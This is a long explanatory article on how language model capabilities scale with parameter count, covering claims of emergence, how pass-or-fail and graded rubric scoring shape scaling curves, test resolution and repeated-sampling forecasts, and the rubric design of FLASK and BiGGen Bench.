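# How language model capabilities scale with parameter count when scored with fine-grained rubrics

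## The claim of smooth scaling and the claim of sudden abilities

Scaling studies measure how the abilities of language models change as the models get larger. A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers usually express a model's size as its parameter count, N, the number of weights it learns in training. A model with 7 billion parameters is called a 7B model.

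During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model adjusts its weights to better predict each next token in a vast body of text. Its average error at this task is the pretraining loss. As models grow, this loss falls very regularly, along a power law of the form L(N) = kN^(−α) + E, where N is the parameter count. Researchers fit the constants k and α to the data, and E is the loss that extra size does not remove. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes only tiny deviations from such fits across several orders of magnitude.

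A scaling curve plots loss or a test score against model size or training compute. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so the step from 1B to 10B parameters takes up as much room as the step from 10B to 100B. A score that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase therefore forms a straight line, which researchers call log-linear.

People usually care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, such as add, plan a trip or explain a joke. Researchers test these abilities with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. They can test a base model, which has only gone through pretraining and often continues a question instead of answering it, or a chat model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions.

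Benchmark scores also go up with size, on the whole. Researchers disagree about the shape of the rise.

### Smooth improvement and emergence

*The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025; first released in June 2024) tested 103 models on 765 free-form questions, covering 77 tasks in nine capabilities, including reasoning, planning, tool use and safety. Each question has its own rubric, which describes what an answer must do to earn each mark from 1 to 5, and a second language model assigns the mark. For a mathematics problem, the criterion might be whether the solution substitutes the variables correctly, rather than whether the answer is "helpful", as in a cruder benchmark. Kim and colleagues report that under this kind of fine-grained evaluation, performance in each capability changes "smoothly and predictably" with model size, which they contrast with earlier reports of emergence.

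The best known of those earlier reports is a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, the score stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rises well above chance past a certain size.

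Most academic work uses this definition, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Some writers instead use "emergent" for anything a model picks up from pretraining without explicit instruction. Some complexity scientists use a much stricter definition, which requires evidence of a simple mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. By that standard, an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient. The argument about scaling curves concerns the definition of Wei and colleagues.

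One of their examples is three-digit addition and subtraction, which they say emerges in the 13B version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy on addition was under 1% for every model with fewer than 6B parameters, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. So an ability can be said to "emerge" at the size where accuracy first rises clearly above zero, well before the model is good at the task.

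MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, on which guessing earns 25%. Models with roughly 10B parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. GPT-3 (175B) and two DeepMind models, Gopher (280B) and Chinchilla (70B), scored well above chance. These three models differ up to fourfold in parameter count, but they used similar amounts of training compute, between 3 and 5 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, so training compute was a more consistent guide than parameter count to which models beat guessing.

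Word in Context took the longest to rise above chance. The test asks whether a word shared by two sentences has the same meaning in both, so guessing earns 50%. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later rose above chance between 62B and 540B parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed, so the flat scores up to 175B had been poor evidence that larger models would also stay at chance.

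Newer models show these abilities at smaller sizes. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on three-digit additions without carrying, which are easier than ordinary addition. Llama 3 8B got 100% right and OLMo 2 7B got 99%. On MMLU, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 52.8% for a 0.6B base model and 62.6% for a 1.7B one. The 1.7B model's score is slightly above the 60% that Gopher reached with about 165 times as many parameters. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.1% for the 1.7B model from a separate test.

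The original Word in Context questions have been public for years and may have leaked into training data, so Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built new tests in the same format for *WiC is Not WSD*. Three chat models with 7B or 8B parameters, answering directly, scored between 58% and 83% on coarse differences in meaning and between 59% and 70% on fine ones. All of these scores are above chance, though they aren't directly comparable with PaLM's because the questions differ. Zhou and colleagues also found that many apparent errors came from ambiguous labels, or from models drawing finer distinctions than the annotators did, so some of what looked like a missing ability may have been due to vague questions.

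A parameter threshold describes one model family, trained in one way. Wei and colleagues expected thresholds to fall. They noted that PaLM at 62B already beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 at 175B did not, and suggested better training data and architecture as possible reasons. The trend has continued. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches the previous generation's 27B model with a tenth of the parameters. But not every small modern model passes the older thresholds. In the Qwen3 comparison, Gemma 3 1B scores 26.3% on MMLU, which is chance level, while the smaller 0.6B Qwen model scores twice that.

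### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

The claims of Kim and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues may be compatible, although they sound contradictory. The two groups measured different things, which is easy to miss because the phrase "fine-grained evaluation" has two meanings.

Score granularity can refer to the number of levels of success that the mark for a single answer can record. Pass-or-fail marking has two levels and a BiGGen Bench rubric has five. Suppose a model adds 417 and 256 and answers 663 instead of 673. Pass-or-fail marking gives this answer zero, the same as no answer, while a graded mark can give it some credit. If models get closer to the right answer before they reach it, graded scores start to rise at a smaller parameter count and rise less steeply. Some researchers argue that this effect of pass-or-fail marking accounts for most reported emergence. *Agentic Large Language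 Models* (2026) still presents both the original claim of sudden abilities and this objection.

"Fine-grained" can also refer to how researchers report results. They can give one number for everything, one per capability, one per task, or one per question, and this level of detail is called task granularity. Unlike finer scoring, finer splitting tends to make a curve less smooth, because it can reveal jumps that disappear in an average.

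Two invented tasks show how. Each is a pass-or-fail test on which small models get 10% right and capable models get 70%.

| Model size | Task A (% correct) | Task B (% correct) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10B | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 100B | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The average rises by 30 points with each tenfold increase in model size, so it is perfectly log-linear, although each task is flat except for a single jump of 60 points. Testing more model sizes in between would reveal two separate jumps in the average, but adding tasks makes each jump smaller. If n tasks count equally, a jump of J points in one task raises the average by J/n. BiGGen Bench has an average of eight or nine tasks per capability, so a task whose score jumped from 1 to 5, the full scale, would raise its capability's score by just under half a point.

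Pooling models from different families can also make sudden gains look gradual. If one developer's models learn a task at 3B parameters and another's at 30B, a trend line through all of them will rise gradually even though each family's scores jumped.

Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task draws on a tiny part of what a model can produce, and that this part can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average.

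There is evidence that something like this happens inside the pretraining loss itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, split the loss as finely as it will go, into the loss on each individual token of a validation text. For their test of model size they trained 60 models of roughly 400M to 6B parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The average loss followed the usual power law. To describe single tokens they used an S-shaped curve:

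ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢ(post) + Δᵢ[1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))]

In this formula, a is the position along the scale axis, measured in compute per token instead of N, and σ is the standard S-curve, which runs from 0 to 1. The loss on token i starts on a high plateau, drops by Δᵢ around τᵢ, and settles at ℓᵢ(post), with λᵢ setting how abrupt the drop is. The drops had much the same shape across tokens and differed mainly in where they occurred. Many came early and progressively fewer came late, and this spread was enough to reproduce the slope of the overall curve.

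A smooth average can consist of many localised transitions, in real models as well as in invented tables. It is less clear how far this applies to abilities, because predicting one token is a much simpler task than planning a journey, and an S-curve can fit a slow decline as easily as a sudden one.

BiGGen Bench is fine-grained mainly in how it marks responses. It reports scores for nine capabilities, which is more informative than one overall score, but each score still averages over several tasks. The "reasoning" score could therefore rise smoothly even if performance on one kind of reasoning jumped.

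### Three meanings of "smooth"

The word "smooth" needs similar care, because people use it for at least three properties and a curve can have one without the others.

The weakest claim of smooth scaling is that scores don't jump. No scaling study can strictly observe a jump, because it only measures scores at separate model sizes. In practice, people call a rise a jump when it looks large compared with the distance between neighbouring model sizes, and that depends on how many models there are. GPT-3, for instance, had no version between 13B and 175B parameters, so nobody knows how its addition score rose from 8% to 80% between those sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but continuous S-curve can look like a jump.

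People also call a curve smooth when a simple formula with two or three constants describes it. For a log-linear score S, the formula is S = a + b·log₁₀(N), where b is the gain per tenfold increase in size. A curve without jumps may not fit such a simple formula. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The fitted curves were continuous but wavy or U-shaped, and on three of the harder tests scores declined among the largest models.

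In the strictest sense, scaling is smooth if a curve fitted to smaller models' scores accurately predicts a larger model's score. A simple formula does not guarantee this, because scores can scatter widely around even a straight line. In the BiGGen Bench data, model size accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in base models' scores. Chance can also make models of the same size perform differently. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), when two such models differ only in their random starting weights, one can solve a task reliably while the other fails it.

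Performance can also be predictable when its curve appears to jump. *Observational Scaling Laws* examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. In many cases, it forecast where the steep rise would come using only models that scored slightly above chance. The forecasts relied on a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks instead of its size alone.

"Smoothly and predictably" is thus two claims, and evidence for the first may have little bearing on the second.

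### Why a sudden ability worries forecasters

Developers commit to training a larger model before they know what it will be able to do. Tests on existing models give some warning of an ability that grows gradually, which leaves time to prepare safeguards, but they give no warning of one that stays at the floor until the next model. Ganguli and colleagues raised this as a problem for safety assurance, because abilities that appear without warning could be harmful. Two years later, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still described the growth of specific capabilities as hard to predict, even though overall capability improved with scale.

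This is why the claim of Kim and colleagues is worth testing. If graded marks pick up partial success in models that still fail outright, they could give the warning that pass-or-fail scores lack. An average over many tasks can be predictable without giving that warning. Suppose a developer has trained the 1B and 10B models from the invented table, sees averages of 10% and 40%, and extends the line to 100B. The forecast is 70%, which is exactly right. The same method forecasts 10% for task B alone, but the model scores 70%. If task B were the dangerous one, the accurate forecast of the average would not have warned the developer.

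## Choosing the score: how pass-or-fail and graded marks shape the curve

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the mathematical argument that pass-or-fail marking can make gradual improvement look sudden.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Their argument begins with the loss on a single token, which they assume falls as a power law in the parameter count N:

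loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The formula leaves out any loss that would remain however large the model became. That simplification suits arithmetic, where each digit of the answer has only one correct value.

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Reversing the logarithm gives that probability, p:

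p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

The probability p that a model gets a given token right climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the researcher marks by exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right independently of the others, its average exact-match score is about p^L.

The researcher could instead use token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If each digit is a token, the answer 663 is at distance 1 from 673. Ignoring extra and missing tokens, the expected distance is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

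For an answer of five tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Going down the table, p rises by 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.10, and the expected number of errors falls by less each time. But exact match rises by more each time, gaining 14 points, then 28, then 33. A researcher who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that the ability appeared somewhere after the first row, although the model in that row already gets half the tokens right.

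The formula also determines where the exact-match curve sits on a logarithmic size axis. Since p^L equals exp(−L(N/c)^α), requiring L correct tokens has the same effect as multiplying the loss by L, and a model must be L^(1/|α|) times larger to compensate. If α is −0.5 and L is 5, the factor is 25, so a 25B model gets all five tokens right as often as a 1B model gets one right. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives a matching factor for answers with several separate fields. In this simple model, the five-token curve has the same shape and steepness on the logarithmic axis as the one-token curve, but lies further to the right. Both curves start with a long flat stretch, and the shift leaves more of the tested models on it, so success becomes visible only at larger sizes.

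Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false and that p is not the same for every token. In addition problems, for example, errors tend to occur together, because one forgotten carry can spoil a digit and the rest of the answer depends on the same procedure. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong, exact match equals p and there is no delay. The formula p^L therefore indicates the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size. The expected number of wrong tokens is unaffected, because averages add up however the errors are related.

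### Rescoring the published cases

If the marking rule causes the jump, then marking the same answers differently should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar late jump on answers of four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size, so the difference in shape must come from the marking. But OpenAI offered only four sizes at the time (350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B), so both curves rest on only four points, with a 26-fold gap between the last two.

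"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also kept exact-match scoring but used more test problems. Every model in the GPT-3 family then scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as predicted by p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

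Most other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so the team turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Jason Wei, the lead author of the emergence survey, had annotated a list of emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on it appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

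The 92% figure is suggestive, but how much it shows depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two measures. If most tasks relied on them, most reported jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other measures rarely showed a jump. They also raise the possibility that curves look sudden by chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations.

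A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google model family whose BIG-Bench outputs were public. The researchers took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct option, so lower is better. A model that raises this probability from 0.30 to 0.49 improves its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.26, but its grade stays at 0. A further rise to 0.51 improves the Brier score by just 0.02 but lifts the grade to 1. With more than two options, the grade also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong ones, which makes forecasting harder. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer took up this difficulty in later work.

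The team also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

These tests show that a marking rule can create an apparent jump, and that it did so in several well-known cases, but not that it explains every case. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the version published at the NeurIPS conference more cautiously called it "possibly responsible for some" of those claimed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who report a tipping point that remains under continuous metrics.

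### When a nearly right answer is worthless

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, compares the effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Barak accepts the argument about metrics but denies that it makes all emergence a mirage. Many real tasks require a chain of correct steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest. Often nobody knows how to break such a task into simpler parts before a model has solved it. In that case no smooth score is available, and the sharp curve is the one that matters to users.

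Some recent benchmarks use strict marking. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, sets mandatory criteria for each task. An answer that fails any of them scores 0, and one that meets them all scores at least 0.40, so the scale jumps from 0 to 0.40. The stated reason is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads, and partial credit would reward the writing.

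Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, show how much pass rates depend on the pass mark. Their benchmark has 130 tasks from healthcare and finance, each with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt normally passes only if it meets every criterion. When they rescored the same attempts with a pass mark of 90% of the criteria, the best model's pass rate in healthcare rose from 24.7% to 62.4%, and the median configuration's rose from 0.6% to 6.4%. Under the strict rule, ten of the 30 configurations never passed a healthcare task. The study does not arrange the models by parameter count, but on a plot that did, those ten would all score zero.

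The same results allow a rough check of the independence assumption. The median healthcare rubric has about 48 criteria. If a model met each criterion independently and with equal probability, a strict pass rate of 24.7% would require it to meet about 97% of them. Nearly 99% of its attempts would then reach the 90% mark, but the actual figure was 62.4%. Failures evidently cluster, with some attempts missing many criteria and others missing none. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how often a model will meet every criterion simply by raising its average graded score to a power.

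A lower pass mark can let through work with a serious mistake, because the criteria do not all matter equally. One DAYJOB task is to decide whether a fund's first reports can go out to a client. An error overstates one holding by about $25.7 million. A model that finds the error but recommends releasing the reports too early can still meet 95% of the criteria.

Alpay and Alakkad's own experiment shows why graded scores should be checked as well as strict ones. They gave nine models six problems with two-part answers. Eight models got no answer fully right and the ninth got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to the requirement that both parts be correct. But when each part counted separately, none of the eight earned more than 1 point out of 6, while the ninth earned all 6. Because the graded score also jumped, the marking rule explains little of the gap.

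### A rubric mean is a sum of pass rates

Edit distance works for arithmetic, but a travel plan has no single correct text to compare against. For free-form answers, researchers use rubrics to record partial success. BiGGen Bench, for example, gives marks from 1 to 5. Whether such marks smooth the curve as edit distance does depends on how the rubric divides the range between a useless answer and an excellent one.

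An answer with a mark of 4 has passed three hurdles: it has reached at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4. Its mark is 1 plus the number of hurdles passed. The average over many answers is therefore

mean mark = 1 + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + P(at least 4) + P(5)

where each P is a share of the answers. Suppose ten answers earn the marks 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Eight reach at least 2, six reach at least 3, three reach at least 4 and one reaches 5. The mean is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.8, the same as adding up the marks and dividing by ten.

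A curve of mean marks is thus the sum of four pass-or-fail curves. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a pass rate as the probability that an underlying continuous score lies above a cut-off. A rubric has four cut-offs, and the shape of the summed curve depends on the sizes at which models begin to clear each one.

An invented example shows the effect. Let x be log₁₀ of the parameter count in billions, and let each pass rate follow the S-shaped logistic curve

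P = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − d)))

where d is the size, on the same logarithmic scale, at which half the answers pass. In one rubric, the four values of d are spread out at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which correspond to about 3B, 10B, 32B and 100B parameters. In another, all four are at 1.25, or about 18B.

| Parameter count | log₁₀ N | Share of fives, spread cut-offs | Mean mark, spread cut-offs | Mean mark, cut-offs together |
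|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0 | 0.0003 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3.2B | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10B | 1 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 32B | 1.5 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 100B | 2 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

When the cut-offs are spread out, the mean mark rises by between half a mark and one mark at every step, while the share of fives for the same answers stays near zero up to 10B and then rises sharply. Advocates of graded marking hope for this result. When the cut-offs are together, the mean mark stays near the bottom up to 3.2B and then gains almost two marks between 10B and 32B. Both rubrics have five levels, but in the second all four pass-rate curves coincide, so the mean is just a single pass-or-fail curve on a longer scale.

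Adding levels to a rubric smooths the curve only if models reach those levels at different sizes. A three-level rubric with cut-offs at 0.5 and 2 would produce a gentler curve than the five-level rubric with its cut-offs close together. In the example, its largest step would cover 20% of the scale, compared with 46% for the five-level rubric. Cut-offs could end up close together if every level depends on the same insight. If a mathematics answer can earn a 3, 4 or 5 only by using the right substitution, models that find it will gain several marks at once.

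The top mark can be unpredictable even when the mean rises smoothly. Suppose the last cut-off in the spread rubric were at 4 instead of 2, so that a model needed 10,000B parameters for half its answers to earn a five. Up to 10B, the mean mark would differ from the table's by less than 0.02, too little to notice. At 100B, it would be 3.9 instead of 4.4, and the share of fives would be 0.03% instead of 50%. The early rise in the mean comes from the lower marks, so it is almost no help in predicting when fives will become common. Predicting that requires looking at each of the four shares separately.

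Researchers can also turn graded marks back into pass or fail. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks each part of an answer from 1 to 5 and takes a weighted average. But its headline result is the share of attempts that score at least 85% overall with no part below 3, which was 32.3%. If someone plotted that share against model size, the graded marks would not smooth the curve.

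### Questions of mixed difficulty

Averaging can smooth a curve even without partial credit, as tasks A and B showed earlier. A benchmark might have four equal groups of pass-or-fail questions, on which models reach a 50% success rate at about 3B, 10B, 32B and 100B parameters respectively. If the pass rates follow the same logistic curves as before, average accuracy at the five sizes is 3.5%, 16%, 38%, 62% and 84%. This is the spread rubric's curve rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, because the arithmetic is the same whether the four cut-offs belong to one question or to four.

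The score on a multiple-choice test jumps only if models begin to favour the right option on many questions at about the same model size, which explains why many pass-or-fail benchmarks never showed a jump. Arithmetic problems with a fixed number of digits are unusually alike, which may be one reason they produced such striking examples of emergence.

The capability scores in BiGGen Bench combine this kind of averaging with graded marks. To separate the two effects, one could plot the share of fives in the existing marks against model size for each capability. If that share also rose smoothly, the mixture of questions would explain much of the smoothness. If it stayed flat and then rose sharply while the mean climbed steadily, the graded marks would explain the smoother curve.

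Mixing easy and hard questions can also make a curve less regular. Zhao describes a benchmark on which larger models get worse or stop improving on the easy questions while getting better at the hard ones. The two trends can cancel for a while, so the average stays flat and then rises once the gains on hard questions outweigh the losses on easy ones.

### Telling a rare success from none

Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute false jumps to a test's limited resolution, which is independent of the marking rule. Resolution is the smallest difference in success rate that a test can detect. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 1%.

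Suppose a model with a true success rate of 0.1% takes a 100-question pass-or-fail test. About 90% of the time it will get every question wrong and score zero, the same as a model that can never succeed. A zero on such a test rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. A family of models could therefore improve from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% and still score zero each time. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success at a rate of 0.1%.

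The top mark of a rubric has the same problem. In the spread rubric above, the 1B model earned a five on 0.03% of its answers, so on the 765 questions of BiGGen Bench it would most likely earn no fives. The mean mark is less affected, because the lower marks are common enough to appear in a sample of that size.

A computer can easily generate extra arithmetic questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, but people have to write the questions for most other tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead let the model attempt each existing question many times. They wanted to keep the pass-or-fail score because they thought a smoother substitute gives little insight into the result people care about.

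Their method, PassUntil, draws random answers to a question and checks each one until r of them have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first passes on its 4,000th attempt scores 0.025%, where an ordinary test would almost certainly record a zero. The researchers stop after at most 10,000 attempts for programming problems and 100,000 for the other tasks.

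The estimates for single questions are rough and, on average, too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate r/K averages about 0.7% when r is 1 and about 0.2% when r is 2, because lucky early passes pull the average up. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time.

Accidental passes matter even on open questions when success rates are this small. In one test, models had to name a film from a string of emojis, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the title. Some titles were ordinary words such as "it", which even a weak model will produce sooner or later, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions. In a rubric study using the same method, mistakes by the judge model could also produce false passes. If the judge wrongly gave a five to one bad answer in a thousand, those errors would outnumber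 the real successes at a true success rate of 0.03%. The study would also need up to 76.5 million judgements, for 100,000 attempts at each of 765 questions.

### What repeated sampling could and could not predict

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03B to 2.4B parameters, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and ordinary text. They expected the success rate to follow

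success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

This is the same curve as for exact match, with α now positive and the answer's length absorbed into c. If it holds, a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is a straight line, which the researchers can fit to small models and extend to a larger one. The points for three tests lay close to such lines.

They then used the models up to 1.5B to forecast the success rate of the 2.4B model. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average over the whole test, and another by fitting a curve to each question and averaging the results. For questions that small models hardly ever passed, the second method also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

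| Test | Training data | Actual rate at 2.4B | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The authors emphasise the first question-by-question forecast, which was off by only 0.05% of the true value. The others were off by about 3%, 2% and 19%. These are good forecasts for success rates that an ordinary test could barely detect. A single attempt at each of the 41 remaining emoji questions would usually have given the 2.4B model a score of zero. But the forecasts extend only from 1.5B to 2.4B parameters, a factor of 1.6, and the authors did not test models of 10B or more.

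Forecasting each question separately helped in three of the four cases because questions improve at different rates. On one programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% at 0.03B parameters to 35% at 0.2B and 80% at 1.5B. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5B model solved it 0.8% of the time. An average over both hides progress on the harder problem until the easier one is nearly solved.

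Better resolution did not make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the points did not lie on a straight line. Success rose without a break, but faster and faster relative to the expected curve, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. They call this pattern accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never passed even in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

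The need to get several steps right cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step follows the expected curve, the success rate on the whole chain either follows it too or falls progressively behind. Early gains come mainly from the steps that improve quickly, and later the slowest step limits progress on the whole chain.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task. If one starts out weak but improves faster with size, it eventually overtakes the others, and the success rate then rises faster. A formula with two such circuits fitted the measurements better than the simple curve, but this was to be expected because it has four adjustable constants instead of two, with at most seven model sizes to fit. The researchers describe their test of the idea as superficial, and they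 fitted these accelerating curves only after they had measured all the models. If the idea is right, even very fine measurements of small models can lead to a wrong forecast, because the circuit that will matter most in a larger model may contribute almost nothing to the small models' scores.

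## Writing the rubrics and checking the judge that applies them

For free-form answers, a graded score depends on the rubric and on the judge model that applies it. Either can change the shape of a scaling curve as much as switching from exact match to edit distance can.

### Four kinds of rubric

In an invented problem, a theatre sells 100 tickets for $680, charging $8 for adults and $5 for children, and the model must find how many adult tickets it sold. The correct answer is 60. The model writes a + c = 100 and 8a + 5c = 680, substitutes c = 100 − a, and gets 3a + 500 = 680. It then makes an arithmetic error, writes 3a = 150, and answers 50.

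| Kind of rubric | What the judge model reads | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| General | How helpful and accurate is the answer, from 1 to 5? | 2 to 4, depending on the judge |
| Per skill | Logical correctness: 1 = wrong throughout, 3 = partly right, 5 = right, including the final answer | 2 or 3 |
| Per question | Use of substitution to find a: 1 = no correct equation, 2 = one equation, 3 = both, 4 = correct substitution but wrong result, 5 = correct substitution and 60 | 4 |
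| Checklist | Both equations right? Substitution right? Arithmetic right? Final answer 60? Result checked? | 2 out of 5 |

Researchers can reuse a skill rubric on thousands of questions and mark the same answer separately for other qualities, such as readability. However, the judge has to decide how far a sound method makes up for a wrong answer. A rubric for a single question sets the credit for each step in advance, but someone has to write a new one for every question. If small models learn to set up equations before they can calculate reliably, their scores will start to rise at a smaller size under the per-question rubric than under the skill rubric, even though both are meant to measure reasoning.

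Checklists are defined by their format, so they can be general or specific. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, uses 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Another benchmark in that survey, SedarEval, adds points for correct steps and deducts them for errors, which distinguishes an incomplete answer from a complete one with a mistake. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) say that yes-or-no items are easy to add up but coarse, and that scales with a description for each level are a middle ground.

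### The design of FLASK and BiGGen Bench

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, started from existing questions. They collected 1,740 of them from 122 datasets and defined 12 skills in four groups:

- logical thinking: correctness, robustness and efficiency
- background knowledge: factuality and common sense
- problem handling: comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition (awareness of what one can and cannot answer)
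- user alignment: conciseness, readability and harmlessness

GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most for each question. People reviewed its choices on 200 questions and accepted about 95% of them. The judge, by default also GPT-4, reads the question, a reference answer, the model's answer and the rubric for each chosen skill. It writes a rationale, then marks each skill from 1 to 5. Each of the 1,740 questions gets three marks, so each skill is scored on 435 questions on average.

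For the 89 hardest questions, which include chess checkmates and advanced mathematics, Ye and colleagues replaced the skill rubrics with checklists. GPT-4 drafted up to five sub-questions per skill, and the researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant ones. The judge still gave a mark from 1 to 5, based on how well the answer satisfied the sub-questions.

For BiGGen Bench, Kim and colleagues had eighteen coauthors each take one capability and write 25 questions across five tasks, while ten native speakers of other languages wrote multilingual questions. The lead author then cut 23 tasks whose questions were mostly confusing or too easy, which left 77 tasks with five questions each. The team used GPT-4 to double the number of questions. They gave it the handwritten questions as examples, had it generate five candidates for each new question, and kept the least similar one. Coauthors then checked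 questions they had not written. The team revised any question that one reviewer faulted and dropped the five that both reviewers rejected, leaving 765.

Each question's rubric comes with a reference answer, and the judge writes feedback before giving a whole-number score. Chat models receive only the question, while base models also receive three worked examples from other tasks. Kim and colleagues left base models out of the multilingual tasks because they often replied in English regardless of what the prompt required.

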